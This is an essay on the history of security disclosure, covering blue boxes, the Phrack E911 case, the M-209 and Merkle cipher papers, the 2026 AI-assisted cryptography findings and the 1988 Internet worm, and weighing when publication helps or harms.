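They gave several arguments for publishing the article besides the slogan that all information should be free. They pointed out that the phreaks had worked out the method by studying the network, not by stealing it. They said the box needed only two simple changes to two circuits, which would be obvious to anyone who knew some electronics and understood how Bell charged for calls. They added that it was legal to explain how burglars open locks or how to make a sawn-off shotgun. They thought that anyone who wanted to suppress true information should have to justify doing so, since nobody can foresee all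 its uses.

The editors also argued that if an outsider worked out how to break a government code, he could publish the method and "it would be up to the government to invent a better one." For telephones, this is their weakest argument. A government can replace a code fairly quickly, but AT&T could not quickly replace its switching equipment, and until it did, every reader had a method that worked. The editors knew this, and warned subscribers that anyone who built the device risked prosecution.

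The recall hurt the magazine financially but did not stop the instructions from spreading. The document index on Exploding the Phone, the website for Lapsley's book, lists a modified version in a British pamphlet and an August 1974 reprint in the Detroit newspaper *Fifth Estate*. The next month, Michigan Bell brought charges over the reprint.

### What the stolen calls cost

*Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*, Kleinfield's 1978 New York Times story, reported that AT&T put its probable losses from toll fraud in 1977 at about $27 million. This was the highest figure since 1972, but it was about 0.15 percent of the roughly $18 billion AT&T took in from long-distance calls that year. The company feared that losses would rise to hundreds of millions of dollars if it stopped pursuing the culprits.

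Most of the $27 million had little to do with phreaks. It also covered people who gave false credit card numbers or charged calls to strangers, neither of which requires knowledge of switching. Gum and Oxford, writing for Bell, put provable losses from electronic devices at only $1 million a year but added that the real total might be many times greater. Rosenbaum has since learned of an internal company memo that estimated losses from phreaking at $50 million a year.

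The estimates range from $1 million to $50 million partly because successful blue box calls left no trace. Phrack's *The Blue Box and Ma Bell* says this made it impossible to estimate the number of calls or the lost revenue. Bell also had reason to give high figures when it wanted tougher laws and low ones when it wanted to discourage imitators.

It is also unclear how much a stolen call cost AT&T. One of Rosenbaum's phreaks rang a pay phone at a London railway station and chatted about the rain with the stranger who answered. He would hardly have paid for that call otherwise, and if the line was idle, it cost the company almost nothing. But businessmen made up nearly half of the 653 blue-box users AT&T had questioned, according to Kleinfield, and they would presumably have paid for many of their calls otherwise.

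Some victims were individuals. Kleinfield describes three people in New York who used blue boxes to sell calls to the poor at supposedly reduced rates that were actually higher than normal. More than 300 customers had fallen for this by the time the telephone company detected the calls. It billed the customers as well, and the sellers got away.

### Twenty years to repair

The fix was to send the control signals over a separate channel that callers could not reach. Gilbertson predicted in 1971 that this would take "a few billion dollars and twenty years." In 1978, Kleinfield reported that much of the country would have the new system by 1981, twenty years after Bell found its first blue box and ten after the Esquire article. Part of the network would still be exposed. During the changeover, a phreak called The Kook told readers of *What May be the End of Blue Boxing* not to throw out their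 boxes yet, because the old signalling was still by far the most common kind.

Meanwhile, Bell tried to catch the users. Lapsley describes a secret programme called Greenstar, which tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million of them. Gum and Oxford assured their readers that privacy had been a prime consideration from the start and that the early detection equipment was fully automatic. Even if the equipment was automatic, a great many innocent callers lost some privacy because of a flaw in Bell's design.

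Prosecution was slow. *Death of the Blue Box* (1991), an article in the surveillance newspaper Full Disclosure, reprints 1970s testimony to a national commission on wiretapping. In Las Vegas, a telephone company gave the FBI about 32 suspicious numbers over six months in 1973. The FBI brought five cases to indictment. Prosecutors declined to prosecute seven others, including a man who had built a box two and a half feet long, which his wife used to call her mother in Miami once a week. An FBI agent thought the same methods would be almost impossible to use in a city of high-rise flats.

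The witnesses asked for a federal law that would also have made it a crime to publish plans for such devices, punishable by up to five years in prison. The commission ran short of time and did not discuss in any detail whether this would violate freedom of the press. The newspaper concluded that the question became moot once engineers had fixed the vulnerability.

Some federal prosecutors thought AT&T should have closed the vulnerability earlier. In Cybersecurity Ventures' *Hacking Before the Internet*, Lapsley recalls a Justice Department memo complaining that AT&T had designed a vulnerability into its network and now wanted the government to deal with the problem by prosecuting people who exploited it. The department became keener to prosecute when it saw how much organised crime was involved.

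Bell might have delayed the spread of the method by never publishing the tones, since Gilbertson spent years on the problem without them and only half a day once he had them. But it could not have hidden them for long, because callers could sometimes hear them in the background of ordinary calls. Joe Engressia, a blind student with perfect pitch, found he could control the network by whistling, and other phreaks discovered that a toy whistle from a box of breakfast cereal produced the same 2,600-cycle note. By the time Bell withdrew journals and had *Ramparts* recalled, it was too late to keep the method secret.

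The case for publicity is not much stronger. Nothing in these accounts shows that the Esquire article made AT&T repair the network by bringing in the new system even a year sooner. Bell had known about blue boxes since 1961 and already had a programme for detecting them. Publicity probably did increase the pressure on Bell by increasing the number of thieves. One well-known phreak told Bell's magazine in 1978 that the company already had equipment that would make at least 95 percent of blue boxes useless, and was wasting its money on security staff instead, though he had no way of knowing what such a change would cost.

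While working other jobs, Engressia instead phoned AT&T's staff to report faults he had found in the network. In 1977, the AT&T company Mountain Bell hired him to analyse problems. His reports did not help thieves, but they also did not remove the need to rebuild the long-distance system.

### Explorers and thieves

The phreaks had their own rules for using the method. The phreak whom Bell's magazine interviewed said he had explored late at night to avoid tying up lines, and that phreaks did not bill innocent third parties. He then admitted that some would bill a large company if they thought it was cheating the public. A Bell security official had testified that this man's own calls had been charged to unsuspecting customers, which he denied. When the interviewer, Margy Friedl, asked what would happen if everyone made free calls, he said, "There'd be a problem, I admit."

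He was helping with *TAP* partly to protect himself. He had been to prison and felt that he had taken the blame for everybody, and he wanted the information "spread thin so there's less pressure on the individual."

Brian Harvey and Wozniak disagreed about making free phone calls at the 1984 hackers' conference. In the transcript that Brand published, Harvey would excuse a schoolboy who wanted to show that he could make a free call, but not adults who had made a "career of encouraging people to be thieves." Wozniak said he had only explored the phone network and had paid for his ordinary calls. He compared himself to people who copy all the software they can find but buy the programs they keep.

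Wozniak's defence works fairly well for his own calls. But he and Jobs also sold blue boxes to other students and raised about $6,000, according to the introduction to Slate's reprint of Rosenbaum's article. Each box came with a slip of paper that read "you have the world in your hands." The buyers had not promised to pay for their ordinary calls, and the sellers could not have checked whether they did. Harvey's complaint was about people who encouraged theft, so it applies much better to Wozniak's sales than to his own exploring, though the transcript does not show anyone raising this point.

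### The emergency-call document

By the late 1980s, phreaks were writing about computers as much as telephones. Craig Neidorf had started the electronic newsletter *Phrack* with a childhood friend when he was sixteen. In February 1989, *Phrack* published an edited BellSouth document about Enhanced 911, the US emergency call system. A year later, federal prosecutors charged Neidorf with fraud and with moving stolen property across state lines. At his trial in July 1990, he was twenty and faced ten felony counts and up to 65 years in prison.

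Denning (1991), who helped the defence as an expert witness, reconstructed the case. In 1988, an intruder named Robert Riggs copied the document from a BellSouth computer through an account with no password. He sent it to Neidorf and asked him to disguise it. Neidorf removed the nondisclosure notice, along with names, places and telephone numbers, and published less than half of the original.

The prosecutors called the document a road map to the emergency system and said that intruders could use it to disrupt or halt service. If this had been true, Neidorf would have endangered lives, and the phreaks' defense that they were exploring would not have excused him. The prosecutors based this claim on a statement by an employee of Bellcore, a research company that worked for the regional telephone companies.

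The prosecutors also put a surprisingly high value on the document. In a January 1990 letter to the prosecutor, BellSouth put the cost of producing it at $79,449, partly by including the full cost of a major computer system, a printer and software. *Phrack*'s sympathisers later circulated the letter under the title *Why the BellSouth E911 Document Cost $79,000 to Produce*. Denning gives the government's figure in the case as $23,900, but neither amount shows whether the document was dangerous.

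At the trial, Neidorf's lawyer showed two pamphlets to the BellSouth employee responsible for the practice that the document described. Anyone could order the pamphlets from Bellcore by telephone, for $13 and $21. The employee had never seen them, and agreed that they contained more information about the system than *Phrack* had printed. The employee also said that BellSouth routinely put a secrecy notice on every new document. Riggs's testimony indicated that he and Neidorf had not conspired.

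On the fourth day of testimony and argument, the prosecutor went through the file paragraph by paragraph with Denning and John Nagle, a computer scientist who had collected public material on the system. Nagle pointed to a public source for its contents. The government dropped all the charges that day. In *Government Concedes 'Doom' Case*, Schuman (1990) called this an embarrassing defeat. Neidorf and his family were left with $100,000 in costs.

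Denning was on Neidorf's side, but the evidence that most damaged the prosecution's case came from its own witnesses. The conduct of BellSouth and Bellcore also makes it hard to believe that they thought the document put lives at risk. Bellcore's security staff learned in October 1988 that it was on a public computer, but the companies took no legal action until July 1989. They then told the Secret Service that the matter was urgent, without mentioning that they had known for nine months.

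Neidorf's conduct was not admirable. He published in *Phrack* a document that someone had taken from a private computer, and he helped to conceal where it came from. But the document contained no passwords, no telephone numbers for reaching a computer and no description of a security flaw. It described how BellSouth organised its office work, whereas Bell's journal had published enough for a reader to build a blue box and make free calls.

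In both cases the telephone companies had a financial interest and the information was already public, so neither fact could have shown which danger was real. The cases differed in whether someone could use the published information to do the harm. In Neidorf's case, nobody outside the companies seems to have checked this properly until he was on trial.

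## When did cryptography researchers keep findings secret?

In 1978, two programmers at AT&T's Bell Labs and a statistician finished a paper on breaking a cipher machine. Unlike the emergency-call document in *Phrack*, their paper described a method that worked. No law prevented them from publishing it, but they held it back after talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government.

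### The M-209 paper

One of the programmers was Dennis Ritchie, co-author of Unix, who told the story in a note on the Bell Labs website. The other was Robert Morris, whose son wrote the Internet worm of 1988. Around 1970 Morris, who often visited the junk shops of lower Manhattan, picked up an M-209, a cipher machine the US Army had used for low-level messages in the field.

The M-209 replaced each letter of a message with another. The operator first set pins on a group of wheels and positioned small movable tabs, called lugs, on a cage of metal bars. These settings determined the replacement for each letter. The wheels turned after every letter, so two Es in the same message usually became different letters. Anyone who worked out the settings could read the message.

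Morris had found a way to do this by hand if he already knew about 75 characters of the original text. The statistician, James Reeds, had been working since his student days on a method that needed only the enciphered message. In the program that the three men developed, Reeds's statistical method found the pins, and a search that also owed much to Morris found the lugs. Apart from the enciphered message, the program used only the frequency of each letter in English. It produced a readable text for about half of the messages longer than 2,000 characters and for most of those above 2,500. Ritchie thought that anyone using the method in earnest would also guess likely phrases, which would presumably have made it work on shorter messages.

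The authors submitted the paper to *Cryptologia*, a journal about codes, and also sent it to the NSA, asking whether the agency would rather they did not publish. Ritchie and Morris then had lunch with a visitor whom Morris called "a retired gentleman from Virginia." He told them that publication was legal, although some people wanted cryptographic methods to be secret from the moment of discovery, like some atomic research. He agreed with the many people at the agency who considered such papers harmless and publication inevitable, but said that others there feared real problems.

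He explained that the NSA cared little about the M-209 itself, but that Reeds's method also worked on machines that particular governments were still using. He admitted that those governments were unlikely to find the paper and connect it with their equipment, but asked whether the authors might use discretion anyway. He also hinted that the agency's results were better than theirs and asked whether anyone would like a consulting contract, an offer Morris described as bringing out the dancing girls. With a security clearance, they could learn how far the field had advanced.

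After more talks between Morris, his managers and the agency, the authors agreed among themselves to "postpone" the paper, without promising anyone anything. Years later Ritchie wrote that none of them regretted the decision. Morris later served as chief scientist of the government's National Computer Security Center. When he was about to retire, Ritchie asked him whether publication was still inadvisable, and Morris said it was.

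The paper finally surfaced in December 2015. In *NSA Museum Library has provided "Hagelin M-209 Cryptanalysis from Ciphertext Alone"*, Young (2015) announced that the NSA museum's library had supplied a copy. The NSA had earlier refused a freedom of information request for it, saying it was a private paper.

### Whom the secrecy protected

The secrecy protected the NSA's ability to read other governments' messages, which may have been valuable, since intercepted messages can reveal plans for a war. But it left the people who relied on the machines exposed to the NSA and to anyone else who discovered the method. If warned, they could have bought better equipment, which the agency wanted to prevent. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first tells the maker of the product, but here the authors told the NSA, which benefited from the flaw.

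Buyers of these machines had reason to feel safe, because a monograph by Barker, published at about the same time, included an appendix claiming that even a very fast computer would take far too long to try every setting. Reeds thought somebody had copied the appendix from the manufacturer's advertising. His method did not need to try every setting, so the claim was irrelevant.

The manufacturer was a Swiss firm, Crypto AG. Greg Miller reported in the 2020 Washington Post article *The intelligence coup of the century* that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the firm in 1970. Ritchie did not name the governments the visitor had in mind, but they may well have been among the firm's customers.

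The paper also mattered to some of Bell Labs' own users, because an encryption command in the 1974 version of Unix exactly imitated the M-209 in software, and an ordinary document easily runs to 2,500 characters. The NSA seems to have worried less about such users. Reeds and a colleague, Peter Weinberger, published an attack on a Unix encryption command in 1984, and Ritchie could not recall any difficulty getting permission. The agency was apparently concerned about a few foreign governments, not about attacks on working systems in general.

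It is hard to say how free the authors' choice was. The visitor made no threat, and Ritchie believed they could have published "without getting into bad trouble." But he also suspected that all three of them had sensed force behind the visitor's courtesy. An agency that offers contracts and access to secrets can influence researchers without threatening them.

The three also had different amounts to lose. For Ritchie the work was an amusing sideline. Morris made contacts that helped his later career. Reeds, who supplied the main idea, was an assistant professor at Berkeley and needed publications. A respected mathematician read the paper and praised it in a letter to the university, but Reeds left Berkeley anyway and joined Bell Labs. He later had a strong career, and Ritchie's note doesn't prove that he left because of the missing publication. Still, Ritchie's lack of regret is only weak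 evidence that the decision was fair, because most of the risk fell on Reeds.

The secret was also less well kept than the formal decision suggests. Before they met, Reeds and Morris had each sent work to Louis Kruh, who collected amateur studies of the machine, and both later realised that it had circulated further. Ritchie thought Barker had probably seen Reeds's notes and missed their main point. If so, the method stayed unpublished for so long partly because Barker had not understood it.

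### Merkle's ciphers

In 1989 the programmer John Gilmore made the opposite choice about a paper by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Merkle had designed two new ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and a function called Snefru that reduced a file to a short fingerprint. He wanted something fast enough for ordinary computers, because the US government's standard cipher, DES, was designed for special hardware and ran slowly as software.

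Khufu splits a small block of data into two halves. It uses one byte of the first half to pick a number from a table of 256 entries and mixes that number into the second half. Then it rotates the first half to bring up a new byte, swaps the halves and starts the next round. It derives the tables from the user's secret key and changes tables every eight rounds. Merkle suggested sixteen rounds as a default but expected people to argue about how many were enough.

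On 13 July, in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) told an internet discussion group that Xerox would not let Merkle submit the paper to a journal. He had heard that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox if the company published it. Gilmore sold nothing to the NSA, and he had a copy that Xerox had been handing out for months without conditions. He offered to mail printed copies to anyone who sent him $10. About twenty minutes later, he put the text online.

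The work was not classified, and Gilmore cited the export regulations to argue that a published paper could go to foreigners as well as Americans. He also made clear that Merkle had not asked him to publish it. Like the MIT hackers, he gave practical reasons for sharing. Fast encryption would stop eavesdroppers on a network from collecting passwords and private mail, and people could use Snefru to check that a virus had not altered a program they had downloaded.

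Public analysis exposed weaknesses in the designs. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of Snefru, Khafre, REDOC-II, LOKI and Lucifer* (1991), the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir showed how to attack Snefru by tracking how small differences between two inputs spread through the calculation. They could find two messages with the same fingerprint within minutes on a personal computer when Snefru processed the data in two passes. Merkle then recommended more passes, which made Snefru slower. Biham and Shamir also broke Khafre with sixteen rounds, using about 1,500 messages of their own choosing. Khufu was harder to break, and the attack that Henri Gilbert and Pascal Chauvaud published on its sixteen-round version in 1994 needed trillions of chosen messages.

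The attack on Snefru undermined the use Gilmore had recommended, because someone who can make two files with the same fingerprint can get people to approve a harmless one and then distribute the other. Gilmore had been too confident, but his posting helped correct the mistake by giving other cryptographers the design to test. If the paper had stayed inside Xerox, Snefru would have been just as weak, but fewer people would have been looking for the weakness.

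The M-209 paper and Merkle's paper therefore raise separate questions. Publishing a working attack on a cipher in use lets readers decipher other people's messages until those people change their equipment. A new design can expose only the people who adopt it, and publishing it lets experts find the flaws before anyone depends on it. Merkle made a similar point about DES, whose designers had kept some of their criteria secret. He saw no particular reason to suspect a hidden trap door, but thought that publishing the criteria would ease the suspicion. The NSA may have feared that a fast, strong cipher would make its targets' messages harder to read. This was a real drawback for the agency, but withholding the paper also denied honest users the cipher's protection.

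AI has recently made such testing much faster. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company's researchers had used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents. They had also found a better attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic published both results because neither affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the next day, welcomed the timing because the world was just choosing new cryptographic methods, and early attacks could show which ones deserved confidence.

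### The findings of December 2026

Five months later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

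The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single company can repair them with a patch. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The two companies said that the findings did not affect the new US standards for these methods and were not an immediate threat to the public. They also brought forward their own switch, to the first half of 2027. The government had announced the discoveries on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the change.

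The announcement gave users a warning and a remedy, neither of which the M-209's users got. Keeping the attack secret protects both users and the government while the weak methods are being replaced, and it may help afterwards too. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to decipher later, and new cryptography cannot protect messages that have already been recorded. Those messages stay safe only while adversaries don't know the attack, which may not last, since two companies independently found weaknesses within months.

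Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend. On the day of the NSA's announcement, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, studied which methods the agency most urgently wanted to replace. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, but that RSA, another common method, might be safe for the time being. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, however, confirmed that Cloudflare had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both were affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

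An official list would have settled this for administrators, who need to know what to replace first, but it would also have shown rival code-breakers where to look. They already had a good idea from Valsorda's analysis, so keeping the names secret after 2 December probably hindered defenders more than attackers. This reasoning doesn't apply to the method, which nobody could reconstruct from the NSA's advice alone.

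The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian made the fullest criticism in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). He complained that NIST, the agency in charge of civilian cryptographic standards, had not named any algorithms either. He understood that the experts who knew the details had agreed to keep quiet, and would risk losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. He feared that panic would lead to a rushed upgrade, which can bring down important systems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, likewise described a messy disclosure in which people speculated about the missing details.

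Some of the confusion came from a second discovery. On 30 November Anthropic had published theoretical attacks on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged them interesting but harmless in practice. Valsorda even found them reassuring, because they suggested that the companies had looked for serious flaws and found none. Such testing matters a great deal now because the replacement methods are relatively new, which is why Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the agency's advice to switch quickly. If researchers had to keep work on these methods secret as well, users would have to adopt them with less reason to trust them.

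Outsiders also cannot judge how serious the withheld December findings are, because only the companies and the government's circle can test them. The attack on HAWK was easy to check, as Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone with the code could see whether it recovered keys. Reports about the December findings differ. Johnson took the joint statement to suggest that AI was not close to completely breaking any modern cryptography. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Both accounts could be true if the attack works on paper but still needs a very large amount of computing power.

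Soghoian also asked whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Nobody without access to classified information can answer this. If the NSA did know, it had a reason to keep them secret, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The agency had the same conflict of interest in 1978, but this time it publicly urged people to stop using the vulnerable methods.

The NSA has also tried to influence what researchers look for next. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.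 VandeHei praised the cooperation as "smart, proactive thinking" but likened the NSA's hidden scrutiny of AI models to a secret regulatory regime.

Soghoian predicted that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited a similar warning from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. These objections apply more to stopping research than to withholding a finished attack, because a company can keep the method from the public for a time and still let its researchers look for the next weakness.

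The proposed rules could also harm individual researchers more than the M-209 decision harmed Reeds, who gave up a publication but kept his notes. According to the other source, the government might classify the work of some cryptographers from outside the United States and forbid them to read it.

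## Why was the 1988 Internet worm explained in full but its code held back?

The method in the M-209 paper could stay secret because few other people had it. In November 1988, programmers at several American universities had to decide what to publish about the Internet worm, which had already copied itself onto hundreds or thousands of computers. Within two days they had largely rebuilt its source code. They then explained in great detail how it worked, but kept the code to themselves.

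### What the worm did

A worm is a program that runs by itself and copies itself from one machine to another. Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell and the son of the Robert Morris who had helped to break the M-209, wrote this one. It attacked two kinds of computer, the VAX and the Sun-3, that ran the Berkeley version of Unix or a system derived from it. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, described its main ways in:

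- Sendmail, the program that delivered mail between machines, had a testing mode in which a message could contain commands for the receiving machine to run. Many manufacturers and administrators had left this mode available.
- Finger, a service that told outsiders who was using a machine, did not check the length of a request. An overlong request spilled into neighbouring memory and made the machine run the worm's instructions.
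- The worm guessed passwords by trying the account name and simple variations, then a list of 432 words, then a whole dictionary. It used any password it found to enter other machines where the same person had an account.

The worm did harm by multiplying. It deleted none of its victims' files and sent no data back to Morris. He had written a check so that two copies on the same machine would detect each other and one would quit, but the check often failed, and one copy in seven skipped it. Copies accumulated until the computers could do nothing but run them. Donn Seeley reports in *A Tour of the Worm* that the main machine in the University of Utah's computer science department became unusable 77 minutes after infection.

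Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The famous figure of 6,000 came from reporters who misapplied a guess. Two MIT officials told a television crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and guessed that perhaps a tenth of MIT's were infected, and reporters applied that fraction to the whole network. The Los Angeles Times' *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case* reported that some researchers thought the true number could be below 1,000.

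Morris seems to have released the worm through a machine at the MIT AI Lab, though mail records at Cornell suggest he may have started it at Cornell. The lab still admitted guests, whom it called tourists, and Seeley accused Morris of "rather ungraciously abusing this hospitality." The lab's old practice of watching guests and blocking troublemakers was useless here because within hours the worm had done damage across the country, on machines whose owners had never agreed to the lab's customs.

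### From the first warning to decompiled code

The fullest account of the response comes from two members of the MIT team, Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. In Eastern time, the main events were these:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 November, 5:02 pm | The worm appears in Cornell's mail records |
| 3 November, 2:28 am | Peter Yee of NASA posts the first public warning |
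| 3 November, 5:58 am | Keith Bostic of Berkeley posts a fix for sendmail |
| 3 November, about 6 pm | MIT staff realise that the worm is also using finger |
| 3 November, 10:18 pm | Bostic posts a fix for finger |
| 4 November, 5 am | The MIT group finishes decompiling the worm |
| 4 November, 9 am | The Berkeley group finishes too |

Bostic's first message also advised people to rename the program that turned source code into runnable software. The worm needed that program on each new machine, so renaming it stopped the worm no matter how it got in.

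The last two entries make the decompiling sound more complete than it was. The Berkeley group was still decompiling the worm the following Monday, and Seeley, who worked with them, said the full job took a week.

A finished program is a long series of numbers. A standard tool called a disassembler can automatically translate these into the machine's elementary instructions. Decompiling is much harder, because a programmer has to reconstruct the original source code in a readable language. The MIT group divided the worm's routines among themselves and did most of this by hand overnight, with a disassembler and a manual for the machine. Seeley's group produced more than 3,200 lines of commented code, which anyone could edit and turn back into a working worm.

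Neither of Bostic's main fixes depended on decompiling the worm. People at Berkeley had worked out the sendmail attack by watching it. At MIT, staff noticed that the worm was running under a user name that only finger used. According to the team's chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Bill Sommerfeld then read finger's source code, guessed the flaw and wrote a harmless test that exploited it to send back the word "Bozo!" Decompiling showed that the worm had not altered files or left something behind to go off later, as people had feared it might.

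### The decision of 5 November

By Saturday, people on a mailing list that Spafford had set up were arguing heatedly about who should have the decompiled code, and several had written privately to MIT asking for it. The MIT team soon agreed not to release the code, but felt strongly that nobody should hide how the worm worked. Most of the other groups had decided the same.

Eichin and Rochlis based the distinction on skill. They accepted that someone could use their description to write a new worm, but that person would need to be a good programmer. Someone with the source code could add a line or two that erased files, then compile and release it. "The energy barrier for this is simply too low," they wrote. If an altered worm appeared before most machines had been repaired, it could do much more damage than the original. Model weights raise a similar concern, because altering them costs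 far less than training a model.

The team, not the MIT administration, decided to keep the code private "until things calmed down" and then consider whom to give it to. Jerome Saltzer, a professor and the technical director of Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, argued forcefully for publishing it at some point. Eichin and Rochlis replied that they might publish it once sites had had time to install the manufacturers' fixes. Saltzer and the team therefore disagreed much less than a summary of their positions suggests.

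The team's paper went through the worm routine by routine, listed its mistakes and printed all 432 words in its password list. They argued that most readers would learn more from this than from the code, since code comes with no explanation of its side effects. They were probably right about worried administrators, but less so about manufacturers that wanted to test their repaired software against the worm itself.

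In practice, explanation and code were not always kept apart. Somebody posted a tool that reproduced the worm's password attack, including its word list, so that administrators could check their own users. Intruders could use it too, but it let administrators find weak passwords at once, and guessing passwords was hardly a secret. The *Boston Herald* printed a picture of the worm's opening lines, which a member of Project Athena had supplied. On Friday afternoon, Bostic posted corrections to some of the worm's own bugs as a joke, which the MIT team had agreed to "with glee". The corrections were useless to anyone without the code, but a day later the same people were worrying about what would happen if the code got out.

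### The Baltimore meeting and the file at Purdue

On Tuesday 8 November, the National Computer Security Center, the part of the NSA where Morris's father was chief scientist, held a meeting near Baltimore for the people who had fought the worm. It excluded reporters, although some researchers objected. The Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) list eleven recommendations, including a round-the-clock coordination centre, emergency telephone lines and better training, but none about the code. Spafford, who could not attend, reported that the participants had also decided not to give their decompiled versions to the general public, because the worm used too many little-known techniques.

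The organisers of the same meeting helped to spread the explanation by copying and handing out the MIT team's rough draft, and the Center included an analysis by Eichin in its proceedings. A Pentagon review team that met the following week wanted the lessons of the attack to be "widely published", according to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988).

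The officials were much more nervous about anything that looked like code. On Wednesday evening Rich Kulawiec of Purdue told the mailing list that he was releasing a disassembler and its output from the worm. The Center telephoned several people at Purdue, including Spafford, to get the file removed. Eventually someone called the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file.

Eichin and Rochlis thought the Center was worried about the wrong thing, because any infected site could easily produce the same disassembly, and the dangerous part, the decompiled code, was not in the file. They also complained that the Center had pushed people around. Spafford described the file slightly differently in the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of ‘Virus’ Program*. He said it held copies of the worm, along with partly disassembled and partly decompiled versions, but nothing that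 someone could use to build a new worm. He said Purdue had removed the file to be cooperative, and that trying to control the information was "a losing battle".

If Spafford was right about the contents, the file was a little less trivial than the MIT team believed, because someone could have tried to restart an unaltered copy of the worm. But hundreds of sites already had such copies, so deleting one more achieved very little. As with the emergency-call document in *Phrack*, officials acted against a file without first establishing what a reader could do with it.

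A month later Kulawiec shared information about the worm again, announcing in *Three papers on Internet worm available via FTP* (Kulawiec, 1988) that anyone could download the detailed papers by Spafford, Seeley and the MIT team from a Purdue computer. He asked only that people do it late at night or early in the morning, to avoid slowing the machine.

### Was a delay worth having?

Spafford called the refusal to distribute the code well-intended, but said it could serve "only as a delaying tactic". An early version of his report said he knew of at least five decompiled versions on 27 November. By 8 December he knew of at least eleven, and was sure that ten times as many existed or were on the way. Seeley said that the worm had "published itself" by sending copies around the country, and that a decent programmer could take one apart.

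Both were right that the code could not stay secret for long. But the number of decompiled versions is a poor measure of whether withholding the code worked. The MIT team was trying to keep it from people who lacked the skill to write a new worm, and most of those who had decompiled it had that skill. Eleven experts with private copies did not defeat this purpose, although each extra copy made a leak more likely.

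The value of a delay depended on how fast people repaired their machines, and many were slow. Bostic had posted fixes for both flaws within about thirty hours of the worm's release, yet a month later Spafford was still hoping to "convince the remaining vendors to issue fixes, and users to install them." Fixing finger properly required its source code, which many sites had never received. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that three weeks after the attack some sites were still off the network because they doubted their own security. Monitoring equipment kept recording infection attempts, apparently from the original worm, until early December. If old copies were still trying to infect machines then, an altered copy that erased files would probably have infected some.

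Spafford's later account mentions no altered version of the worm. This is weak evidence that withholding the code helped, because nobody knows whether anyone wanted to make one. Reporters heard a false rumour of a second outbreak that November, which seems to have come from the Purdue file and a fragment of decompiled code that had sat in a mail queue for days.

The delay was also a problem for administrators, who wanted to see for themselves that the worm had done no damage and that they had closed every hole. Spafford considered this a valid interest, especially for software manufacturers. He also suggested that a clever attacker might have released a harmless worm everywhere and a more destructive version on a few chosen machines. He thought this highly unlikely, but nobody had organised a comparison of copies from different sites, so nobody would have noticed. MIT's assurance that the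 worm was harmless applied only to the copy MIT had examined.

Private sharing could have met much of this need, and partly did. Spafford based his report on three versions by other people, and the MIT team saw one by Don Becker of the Harris Corporation that they found the most readable. But access depended on knowing the right people. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no Unix expert on site, told the Baltimore meeting that most of the information it received was inaccurate. No manufacturers came to the meeting, though they had to repair the software that most customers used.

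Despite his objection, Spafford did much the same as the MIT team. His report included almost no source code from the worm, citing concerns about the "immune system" of the Internet's machines, and he wrote it so that making a new worm from it would take considerable effort. In the later account he printed the commands the worm had sent to the machines it attacked and the few instructions it had inserted into finger. By then, most people who were going to install the fixes had presumably done so.

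A delay of some weeks therefore seems to have been worthwhile. The case for secrecy weakened as machines were repaired, and secrecy would have been hard to defend after a year or two. The code may have remained obscure for longer than Spafford expected. When the subject came up on a security mailing list in October 1994, Robert Matthew Barrie pointed to Spafford's paper and the partial code it contained (*Re: Internet worm source code*, 1994).

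### How openness helped

The people who fought the worm were convinced that free access to information had helped them. Eichin and Rochlis noted that every site that responded quickly and understood the worm had the Unix source code. Universities did better than companies and government laboratories. MIT as a whole and Berkeley also stayed connected to the network, which let them exchange findings, while many other sites disconnected.

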